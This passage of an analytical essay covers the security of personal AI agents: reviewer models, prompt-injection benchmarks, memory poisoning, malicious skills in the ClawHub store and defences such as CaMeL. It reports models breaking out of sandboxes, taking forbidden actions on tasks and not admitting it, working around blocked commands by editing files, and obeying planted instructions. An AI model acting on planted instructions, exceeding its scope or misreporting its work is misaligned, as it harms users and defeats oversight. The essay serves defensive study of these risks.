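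Part of the reason was that auto mode at the time let the agent edit files inside the project without review. When the expected command was unavailable, the agent often got the same result by editing a file, and such edits made up 93 of its 253 actions. A personal agent could similarly get around a check on outgoing email, for example by pasting the thread into a calendar invitation that goes to all the speakers.

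The two tests also required the reviewer to make different judgments. Anthropic's testers faced a clearly dangerous command, while the university researchers concentrated on cases where it was unclear what the user had allowed. The email to Paul is closer to the unclear cases. If the traveller and Paul had fallen out by phone the week before, even a reviewer that understood every email in the mailbox could not know.

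OpenAI uses the same approach in Dots, under the name auto-review. According to Tom's Guide, actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information are checked against the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements. OpenAI also uses auto-review, along with a sandbox and activity records, for persistent agents that it runs itself. OpenClaw offers a version of auto-review to people who use OpenAI's models.

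The agent's own model still matters a great deal. OpenAI tested two models in simulated workplaces under the confirmation policy that users get by default. It classed 3% of the results from GPT-6 Astra, which powers Dots, as misaligned, compared with 8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The policy was the same for both, so the improvement came from the model. The tests were deliberately difficult, so neither figure predicts how often an ordinary user will have trouble.

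### What is on by default

| Remedy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Prompts only for riskier actions | On by default in Muse and Dots |
| Prompts that show the effect | Built into ChatGPT Wallet, which is limited to some Pro subscribers in the US; OpenClaw highlights hidden commands |
| Time-limited permissions | Muse offers "allow one time", but users can choose "allow always" |
| Spending caps | Planned for ChatGPT Wallet |
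| Undo | Depends mostly on the connected app |
| Reviewer model | On by default in Dots and in Claude Code's Pro, Max and Team plans; optional in OpenClaw for users of OpenAI's models |

The reviewer model spread quickly. Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, announced on 7 August that it would become the default, and switched it on for new sessions a week later. It also stopped charging for the extra computing on the affected plans. Microsoft, by comparison, took six years to turn Office macro blocking from an option into the default. Macro blocking stopped people from doing things, whereas a reviewer model removes prompts that people already disliked. When a protection makes a product more convenient, premise 4 is easy to satisfy and competition pushes makers to adopt it.

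An agent that no longer stops to ask for approval can also work for hours, so a user who once approved 50 actions in an afternoon may now let it take 500. If the reviewer misses bad actions at a tenth of the user's rate, but the agent takes ten times as many actions, about as many bad actions will get through as before. Anthropic still advises people to check high-risk changes themselves.

Attackers will also try to fool the reviewer. A planted instruction that fools the agent might fool a second model that reads the same page. A maker can reduce this risk by showing the reviewer only the user's request and the proposed action, not the emails and web pages the agent read. But then the reviewer would see an instruction to forward a thread to six speakers without seeing what Marta had said about Paul.

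## Training models to resist planted instructions and stay within their task

Sandboxes, approval prompts and reviewer models protect users when the agent's own model obeys the wrong person, as it sometimes will. Users would need these protections much less if makers could train models not to do this. Training would also bother users less than any other protection, because a model that ignores an instruction planted in a hotel review can still book the hotel. How well training works is therefore the main test of premise 4, that makers can protect agents without making them less useful.

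### Why the weakness persists

Ordinary software has had a similar problem. To look up a customer's orders, a shop's website might take the name a visitor types and paste it into a command in SQL, the usual language for querying databases. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types SQL instead of a name, which can change the command so that the database may return every customer's records.

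Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a gap in it, and separately sends the text to fill it, such as a name. The database has already interpreted the command, so it treats that text only as data, even if it looks like SQL.

Data execution prevention, a processor defence that stops code from running in memory marked as data, is a comparable barrier. Attackers partly got around it by reusing code already in the program, but they could no longer simply write their own code into that memory and run it.

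A language model has no place for such a barrier. It receives the user's request and the hotel's web page as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. A maker can put labels around the hotel's text and train the model to ignore instructions inside them. But the model learns to do this from examples, and it may fail on text unlike those examples.

Comparing prompt injection with SQL injection can therefore mislead security staff into expecting a similar cure, David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He thinks there may never be one. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused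 deputy, but with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage. He suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a task that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

SQL injection attacks date from the 1990s and peaked around 2010. Although the flaw can be fixed, it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made it rare in websites. David C fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches if companies build AI into most applications without planning for such attacks.

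His argument shows that training can't guarantee a model will resist planted instructions, but it leaves open how often a trained model will fail. People have no firm boundary between data and instructions either, yet few would forward their mail because of an instruction in a hotel review.

### Attack success rates since 2025

The best record of failures comes from Gray Swan, a security company that holds competitions in hijacking AI agents and turns the most effective attacks into benchmarks. In spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to hijack 22 models, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. For a selection of the attacks, a single attempt worked 20 to 60% of the time, depending on the model, and ten attempts were nearly always enough.

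Instructions hidden in websites, documents or emails worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the model. The gap has lasted, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct attacks but failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content.

In a later competition, attackers also had to keep the user from noticing. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models and that at least one attack succeeded against each model. The paper on the results, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

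Gray Swan's current benchmark grew out of these competitions. It tests whether attacks can make an agent steal private data, destroy files, take over a system or make a payment. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. The benchmark reuses attacks that people wrote earlier, often against other models, so the attacker does not adapt to the model under test.

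| Date of results | Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | – | 2.0% |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark (Meta) | – | – | 16.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | – | – | 20.0% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
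| September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | – | – | 9.2% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | – | – | 2.3% |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | – | – | 64.7% |
| December 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | – | – | 94.3% |

The 2025 figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the July figures are from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The September figures are from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, which describes the model's safety tests. The December figures are from a tracker that Gray Swan launched on December 1, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and, for Kimi, in Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

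Results from different dates are not strictly comparable. The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, probably because the September results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. If the test had stayed the same, Opus 5 would have looked safer than it was.

Comparisons between models tested on the same date are more reliable, and they show progress. The September attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 6.5% against its predecessor, Fable 5. Other makers are catching up. The rate for the best model from outside Anthropic was 16.5% in July, 9.2% in September and 2.3% in December, when iAfrica described Anthropic's models as "close behind" Google's.

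Google's own safety report also describes strong results for Gemini 4 Argon. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi calls the model's resistance to injection "world class" but complains that Google compares Argon with whichever earlier Gemini model makes it look better.

The table has no figure for either of the two big consumer agents. Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta's Muse Spark was tested before the Muse agent came out, and Meta says it trained the agent's model to be aware of prompt injection. Both agents also have filters and other safeguards around the model.

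The risk also depends on the type of work. Fable 5.1 failed most often in tests where it operated a computer through the screen, as an agent does when it clicks through an airline's website. In those tests, 4.1% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in programming and none when the model called tools directly.

### From one attempt to a hundred

A low rate per attempt can still add up to a high risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then over *n* attempts:

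*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a planted instruction succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. If training cuts the success rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 10%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts still has about a 63% chance.

Real attempts are not independent, as the results for Opus 4.5 show. Single attempts succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and more than 99% in 100, but The Decoder reports 33.6% and 63%.

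These numbers fit a simple explanation in which the attacks could never succeed in 37% of the test situations, and each attempt worked about 7.5% of the time in the other 63%. That gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100. Other explanations are possible, but if this one is right, repeating an attack would eventually work in the situations the model handles badly but wouldn't help in those it handles well.

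Attacks on different users aren't independent either. Anthropic warns that one email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. At a 1% success rate, independent attempts would hijack about ten of the thousand agents. But if the agents all run the same model and react in the same way, there might be a 1% chance of hijacking all of them. The average number of victims is the same in both cases, but a shared weakness could produce an outbreak like the Blaster worm.

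### Attackers who adapt

The formula understates the risk from attackers who learn from their failures. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks against each of 12 published defences. The reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The original tests had mainly used attacks that weren't designed to beat the particular defence being tested.

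Anthropic cites this study in the Fable 5.1 system card and warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It therefore also uses an automated attacker from Gray Swan. The attacker trained on 40 programming scenarios against earlier Claude models, then got 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against the newer models. Anthropic ran the tests with and without its probes, which look for planted instructions in whatever a tool returns.

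| Model, with step-by-step reasoning on | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 looked almost immune to attacks on programming tasks in the fixed benchmark, yet this attacker succeeded against it in more than three-quarters of the scenarios. Sonnet 5 did best against this attacker, although it had done worse than Opus 5 on the fixed attacks in July. A buyer who chose an agent by its score on one test could easily pick one that does worse on another.

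Anthropic describes these conditions as deliberately generous to the attacker. A criminal usually can't practise an attack on the exact task a stranger's agent will perform, and repeated failures may attract attention. But anyone can open an account with a popular agent and practise on it.

Repeated attacks also succeed more often against agents that use a screen. In a February 2026 test, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, VentureBeat reports. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

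Attackers also succeed more often when they hold a conversation with a model than when they send a single message. Cisco tested 15 models by typing attacks directly rather than planting them in a document. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% for single messages to 24.7% over several turns. An agent that answers email could give a stranger a similar chance to keep trying.

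Web browsing seemed the hardest case for a while. Anthropic explains that any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry an instruction, and that an attacker who influences a browser agent can make use of the many things it can do. In late 2025 the company reduced its browser extension's failure rate against an adaptive attacker to about 1%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes this as a meaningful risk and the problem as still unsolved.

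By July 2026 no attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is impressive, but "solved" is too strong. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be about 2%. They were not a random sample, and Anthropic developed its browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, according to its September card. Some of them still worked on newer models when the safeguards were off.

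### False memories in a live OpenClaw

Most of these tests measure whether a model immediately obeys a planted instruction. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues measured how their live OpenClaw agent behaves after an attacker has altered its files. They kept Stripe in test mode and controlled every recipient email address.

The researchers chose 12 harmful outcomes, such as emailing the owner's passport scan to an outsider, cancelling all of a business's subscriptions or permanently deleting emails. They tried to cause each one with an ordinary OpenClaw, and again after planting false memories, altering the files that describe the owner and the agent's rules, or installing a malicious skill. They ran 88 test cases five times on each of the four models. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the agent took the harmful action.

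| What the attacker had planted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | 25.0 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| False memories | 44.2 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 89.2 |
| Altered profile or rules | 33.1 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 85.4 |
| A malicious skill | 55.4 | 57.7 | 71.5 | 88.5 |

The choice of model mattered, but even Opus 4.6 became at least three times as likely to do harm. The models were still cautious about dangerous actions, but the planted files made those actions look safe. For example, an agent that knew login details were sensitive still uploaded them, because the owner's profile listed the attacker's address as a backup location.

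The real risk could be higher or lower than these figures. The researchers counted an attack as failed if the agent asked for confirmation, and users often approve such requests without reading them. But they planted the memories by prompting the agent directly, which is easier than hiding instructions in an email, and newer models might resist better.

The researchers also tried to protect Sonnet 4.5, the weakest model overall. False memories still worked 55% of the time after they added safety rules to its instructions, such as confirming before acting on outside systems. A checklist that the agent had to go through before acting cut the rate to 17.5%. But malicious skills still worked 63.8% of the time, mainly because some contained code that ran without the model reading it. Better training doesn't help much against code the model never sees. Harmful instructions written in a skill's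 text worked on Opus 4.6 only 3.3% of the time, but hidden code worked every time.

Another defence was to instruct the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its memory or profile files. Averaged over the four models, the share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87% to 5%. But the share of legitimate changes that got through also fell, from 100% to 13.2% or less. An agent protected like this would rarely learn that its owner prefers aisle seats unless the owner approved the note. Premise 4 rules out this kind of loss of usefulness, although an owner who didn't mind more prompts could recover some of it.

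### Designs that don't trust the model

If the model can't keep instructions and data apart, developers can try to do so with the software around it. The best-known attempt is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL divides the work between two models and ordinary software.

For the Lisbon trip, the first model would see only the user's request. It would write a short program to find the thread with Marta, extract the dates, search for flights on those dates, and book one. The second model would read the thread and return the dates, but it would have no tools. Ordinary software would run the program and label each piece of information with where it came from and who is allowed to see it. Before each tool call, the software would check those labels against a set of rules.

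Suppose a hotel review tells AI assistants to forward the guest's mail. The review might fool the second model, but that model can't send anything, and the program has no step for forwarding mail. This protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the review. The attacker could still get the model to return a false date or praise a bad hotel, because CaMeL controls what the agent does with information but doesn't check whether it is true.

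On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without the guarantee. CaMeL has the most trouble when the next step depends on what the agent reads. For example, a user might reasonably ask an agent to "do whatever Marta asks in her last email", but nobody can write the program for that request without reading the email.

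The labels could also catch the email that offended Paul. If only Marta and the user may see their thread, the software would stop the agent from sending that email to him, even without an attacker or a reviewer model. But the arrival date has the same label because it came from the same thread, so a harmless message with only the date would also trigger the check. The user would either be asked to approve both messages, which brings back approval fatigue, or have to write more detailed rules.

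Meta published a simpler rule, the Rule of Two, in October 2025. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these: text from untrusted sources, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the power to change things or communicate with outsiders. If a task needs all three, the agent must be supervised by a person or through some other reliable check. David C mentions a related idea, that a model reading someone's text should keep only the privileges that person has, so an agent reading a hotel's page could do no more than the hotel could.

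The Lisbon booking needs all three abilities, so under Meta's rule the agent has to ask the user for approval. Meta explained the rule with examples but did not measure how many tasks agents could no longer complete on their own. How much usefulness is lost depends mostly on how well people supervise, and experience with Claude Code's approval prompts suggests they do it badly.

Consumer products use parts of these ideas. Dots' read-only research mode follows the Rule of Two because it removes the ability to act. Muse has all three abilities but stops before purchases and emails, which fits the rule until the user chooses "allow always". PYMNTS reports that Microsoft has developed FIDES, which tracks information flow similarly to CaMeL. But none of the main personal agents is known to use such a design in full. Their makers rely on training, filters and confirmation for everyday tasks, with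 isolation as the fallback.

Meta doesn't expect training to be enough. Sheasha writes that the company pays outside researchers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. The size of the reward suggests Meta thinks such flaws exist but are hard to find.

Premise 4 therefore holds only in a weaker form. Developers can make hijacking much rarer without users losing anything, and they can rule out some attacks completely if users give up some tasks. They can't yet rule out every attack while keeping every task. The weaker form is enough to predict stronger defaults, because users of hosted agents get a better-trained model without changing a setting.

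On the September benchmark, the success rate for a single attack attempt fell from 0.4% with Opus 5 to 0.1% with Fable 5.1. That drop would offset a fourfold increase in hostile text, provided attackers didn't adapt, so it doesn't settle whether users will be safer.

### Staying within the task

An agent can also exceed its instructions when nobody is attacking it. If the user's card fails while the agent is booking the flight, the agent might use a partner's card number it finds in an old email. Training may work better against this problem because no one is searching for situations where the model behaves worst. A model that fails 3% of hard tests could fail much less often in ordinary use, whereas an attacker can turn an attack that works 3% of the time into one that works reliably.

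In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every model it tested tried to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tasks by taking an action that was out of scope or explicitly forbidden. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). When the testers asked afterwards, the models often didn't admit it, so an owner who relies on the agent's own account could miss the problem.

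That summer, OpenAI agents had also gained internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI company. On 28 September, a day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A safety executive said the model "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization", CBS News reported. Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn* adds that OpenAI was dissatisfied with how the model reported its work to users. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, played the decision down, saying the model was slightly worse on a few tests.

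The decision shows that a company will sometimes hold back a product over its behaviour, even under competition. But Dots launched the next day on GPT-6 Astra, whose record is mixed. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, it misbehaved less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, an AI Security Institute study published the day OpenAI announced its decision found that GPT-6 Astra broke safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, Thanh Niên reports. Both results could be right, since a model may behave well in some tasks and badly in others.

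Anthropic's test results show how quickly a maker can reduce how often its models break out of a sandbox. It gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out, so a well-behaved model should have given up on them. Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Two other recent Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, did so in 3.3% and 5.1%.

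Some of that improvement may not carry over to real use. Output from Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, mentioned suspicion of a test more often than output from any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Summer Yue's agent had also behaved well for weeks on a test inbox.

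## Add-ons and self-hosted agents

Meta and OpenAI can change the protections in Muse and Dots for all users at once, but nobody can do this for every copy of OpenClaw. Its developers choose the defaults for new installations, but each owner picks the model, settings and add-ons and decides when to update. This makes the argument from history harder to apply to OpenClaw.

Most OpenClaw owners get their skills from ClawHub, the project's public store, and the developers can change the store's rules for everyone at once. We should therefore expect protections to improve faster in the store than on owners' machines.

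### What a skill can do

Each skill is built around a text file called SKILL.md, which the agent reads and follows when a task calls for it. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) warns that skills are third-party code with access to the owner's system. Many come with "setup" steps, such as pasting a command into a terminal or downloading a program.

Suppose the Lisbon traveller runs OpenClaw at home and installs a skill for finding cheap flights. The skill contains a page of sensible advice about fares and a one-line instruction to install a helper program first. If that program steals passwords, the model's training against hostile web pages may not help much, because the owner chose to install the skill. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness when they hid code in skills.

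Criminals were using this trick by early February 2026. The security firm Koi (2026) found skills with professional-looking documentation and a "Prerequisites" section. Windows users had to download a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't see inside. Mac users had to paste in a command that fetched Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data and more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

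A few skills were subtler. Two tools for searching a prediction market worked as advertised, but one line deep in the code gave an attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. A fake weather skill sent OpenClaw's file of secret keys to an outside address.

### How many skills were malicious

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Skills on ClawHub | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
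| Early February | Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| 16 February | Koi | More than 10,700 | 824 | About 8% |
| June | OpenClaw | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

The counts behind this apparently dramatic fall are not strictly comparable. Koi's second figure adds to its first, while OpenClaw counted only the latest public versions, after months of removals. OpenClaw put another 25,504 skills in a separate "suspicious" category.

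The February figures reflect how fast a few people could upload more than how many attackers there were. Koi attributed 335 of the first 341 malicious skills it found to what appeared to be a single campaign. VirusTotal traced 314 malicious skills to one account, which offered tools such as finance trackers and social-media tools.

Nobody knows how many owners lost anything. That account's skills had almost 7,000 downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* (2026), but a download doesn't mean the malware ran. Download counts are also easy to fake. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly, who now leads security at OpenClaw, had inflated the count of a harmless test skill to show how readily people would install it.

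The Hacker News (2026) reports that, at the time, people needed only a week-old GitHub account to upload a skill to ClawHub. Paul McCarty, a researcher who separately counted 386 malicious skills, contacted the project several times. According to McCarty, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said he was too busy to address the problem.

### What older stores managed

ClawHub's early numbers were not unusual. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal and colleagues at Google, 2015) reported that nearly 10% of the extensions submitted to Chrome's store were malicious. Google removed half of these within 25 minutes of their creation. Fewer than 100 escaped immediate detection, but those infected more than 50 million people. A store can therefore catch nearly all malicious add-ons and still fail to prevent most of the harm if the ones it misses become popular.

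Review also works badly when a trusted developer is the victim. In 2015 some app makers used a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools without realising it, and Apple's reviewers approved the resulting apps, which about 128 million people downloaded. In December 2024 attackers tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven into giving them access to its Chrome extension, then sent a malicious update to some of the extension's 400,000 users.

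Restricting installation from outside official stores seems to help. In 2014 Google stopped most Windows users from adding Chrome extensions that were not in its store, and a year later it reported a 75% fall in requests for help with removing unwanted extensions. In 2017 Google found harmful apps on 0.09% of Android devices that used only its store and on 0.82% of those that also installed apps from elsewhere. Part of that gap may be due to the kind of person who looks for apps elsewhere.

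OpenClaw's developers have ruled out this kind of restriction. In their May 2026 plans, they wrote that OpenClaw should not "pretend users do not own their own machines", and that people will keep installing plug-ins from GitHub or from files that someone sends them. They want to make the store the safer choice instead. This approach fits the reasons people choose a self-hosted agent, but it gives up a measure that has had some of the best results in other stores.

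### ClawHub's defences

ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal in February, within weeks of the first reports. The five older protections all took far longer to adopt. Scanning disrupted almost nothing that honest publishers were doing, and VirusTotal had publicly offered to help. The scan could approve a skill, attach a warning or block the download, and ClawHub rescanned every skill daily (The Hacker News, 2026). The maintainers cautioned that this was "not a silver bullet".

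OpenSourceMalware, a research community, found 37 skills from one account in the ClawHub store that kept their malicious part on an outside website. ClawHub could inspect the skills, but it had little power over the website, and the attacker could change what was there after the inspection.

By June, ClawHub was checking every new version of a skill before publishing it. In a post about the change, OpenClaw says that VirusTotal looks for known malware, a second scanner looks for dangerous patterns in code, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for hidden instructions and excessive access. An AI agent then weighs the three scanners' findings along with the publisher's history and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

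The three scanners hardly agreed, though the developers had expected them to mostly agree. Only 468 skills, or 0.7%, were flagged by all three. SkillSpector flagged almost half of the store but only 14 of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of them. Many legitimate skills need broad access, so flagging broad access doesn't separate them well from malicious ones.

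Since 38% of skills carry the "suspicious" label, owners may learn to ignore it, as people did with the warning bar for Office macros. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* says that a good result doesn't guarantee a skill is safe, and advises people to check the publisher, the permissions and the list of changes themselves. An expert might do this, but someone who just wants a skill that finds cheaper flights probably won't.

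The scanners also missed some known techniques. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two of them, published on 17 May, used almost the same fake prerequisite as the February campaign. Another added 22 megabytes of filler after its harmful command, because many scanners skip very large files. Other researchers had exposed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

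The remaining two skills contained no conventional malware. One posed as a financial adviser and fetched its product recommendations from the publisher's website, so the publisher could change the advice after installation. The recommendations included links that earned the publisher a commission. The other skill got agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency in a scheme to inflate the price of a new token. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

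### What has shipped since May

In May, OpenClaw's developers said the software should refuse to install any release that ClawHub had marked as malicious and quarantined, and they showed it doing so. ClawHub's current rules also let moderators hide a listing, revoke it or hold everything from one publisher. These measures mainly stop new installations, whereas Google can disable a malicious Chrome extension in browsers that already have it. Disabling installed skills would not have fully stopped some of the February ones, because they set up a scheduled task that kept running after the owner removed the skill.

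The largest addition since then is the Skill Card, which has come with every published skill since June. It lists who published the skill, what it can do and what the scanners found, and ClawHub checks these details instead of relying on the publisher's description. By late November, OpenClaw had also added a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent.

Work on trusted publishers has made less visible progress. In the May plans, the developers were only exploring special tiers for official packages and for publishers who accept stricter review. By September ClawHub had a section called "Official", which covers part of the idea. The need for it had been clear since June, when the security company Manifold found 23 add-ons by outsiders with names that began "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/", according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*. None appeared to be malicious. ClawHub removed them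 within two days and tightened its naming rules.

OpenClaw's developers also try to stop old flaws in the agent itself from coming back. After fixing one, they can write a rule that describes the faulty pattern, and software checks every proposed change for it. They had 148 such rules in May. The rules work best on mistakes that someone has already found, so outside review still matters. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reported in September that the security firm Trail of Bits had found 24 more vulnerabilities, two of them serious and none critical. Some let an agent's running task keep its access after the owner had withdrawn it. OpenClaw fixed every flaw that needed action.

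### What owners complain about

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (October 2026) studied a wider range of security problems with OpenClaw. They used two language models to search more than 25,000 Reddit posts about it from January to July for likely cases, then checked the results by hand, which left 162 posts. They added 180 security reports from the project's GitHub page and matched each problem to a standard software security catalogue, finding 521 instances of 59 types of weakness.

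| Kind of weakness | Share of instances |
|---|---|
| Access, such as weak logins or overly broad permissions | 35.3% |
| Exposure of private data | 18.4% |
| Injection, including planted instructions | 16.7% |
| Running unsafe code, including skills | 11.7% |
| Poorly protected passwords and keys | 6.7% |
| Network, resource and monitoring problems | 11.2% |

Access problems were twice as common as injection, although injection gets more attention from researchers. Two owners had problems that didn't require an attacker. One connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, and it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The other woke up to find that the agent had retried a failed task all night and used about two million tokens, which owners typically pay for.

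Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that anyone could exploit the reported problems, and many of the reports may be wrong. In a post about its security work, OpenClaw said its maintainers had rejected as invalid 95 of the 109 vulnerability reports that senders had marked as critical. People also post about failures more than about uneventful use, so the percentages describe complaints rather than the risk to a typical owner.

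In replies on Reddit, Akhond and colleagues found 543 suggestions for protecting OpenClaw. The most common were limiting its access (27%) and isolating it (17%). They conclude that owners are making up for weak or missing safeguards, and that OpenClaw should build in safeguards and turn them on by default.

Some defaults are already sensible. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an ordinary installation accepts connections only from the owner's computer, and most chat services make a stranger enter a pairing code before the agent will respond. But by default, an agent with messaging tools can send messages across conversations and services, which is close to what the Discord user complained about.

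The official container images are another exception, because they accept connections from other machines by default. Redditors often recommend a container to limit the damage an agent can do. An owner who follows that advice may make the agent easier for strangers to reach, unless they also require a login.

### Exposed and outdated copies

SecurityWeek (2026) reports that on 31 January 2026 the internet-scanning company Censys found 21,639 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the public internet. Some of these presumably required a password, so not everyone who could reach them could control them. Wang and colleagues estimate that more than 220,000 copies were deployed, which would mean that perhaps a tenth were exposed, but this share is unreliable because the two figures come from different weeks and OpenClaw was growing fast.

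Keeping an agent off the public internet was not enough to protect it. In OpenClaw versions released before 29 January, a malicious web page could steal a login token through the owner's browser, connect to the agent, switch off its safety controls and run commands. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that this worked even on a copy that accepted only local connections, because the owner's browser could make the local connection. OpenClaw had a fix before the flaw became public on 3 February, so each owner's risk depended on how soon they installed it.

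Other projects repeat such mistakes. In August, researchers described a similar flaw in Paperclip, a tool for managing teams of agents. Paperclip treated every request from the owner's computer as if it came from an administrator, according to SC Media's *Paperclip authorization bug exploited, leads to control plane takeover*. When OpenClaw fixes a flaw, Paperclip's users benefit only if Paperclip's developers notice and copy the fix.

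There seem to be no good public figures on how quickly OpenClaw users install updates. Users have a reason to wait, since an update can break an agent they rely on. OpenClaw's developers published an apologetic-sounding post, "OpenClaw Had a Rough Week", about two releases in late April. They have since worked on keeping updates from breaking working agents, and they offer a slower release channel for people who value stability.

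WordPress, the free software behind a large share of the world's websites, shows how automatic updates can help. Like OpenClaw, it runs on machines its developers don't control, and its users add plug-ins written by strangers. Since 2013 it has installed its own security fixes by default. When its developers found a serious flaw in January 2017, they released a fix but didn't disclose the flaw for six days, while most sites updated themselves. Attackers still defaced more than 1.5 million pages on sites that had not updated.

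The main remaining problem is plug-ins. The security company Patchstack counted 7,966 new vulnerabilities in WordPress software in 2024. Seven were in WordPress itself, and 96% were in plug-ins. OpenClaw could develop the same way, with a core that gets steadily safer and many little-used skills that nobody maintains.

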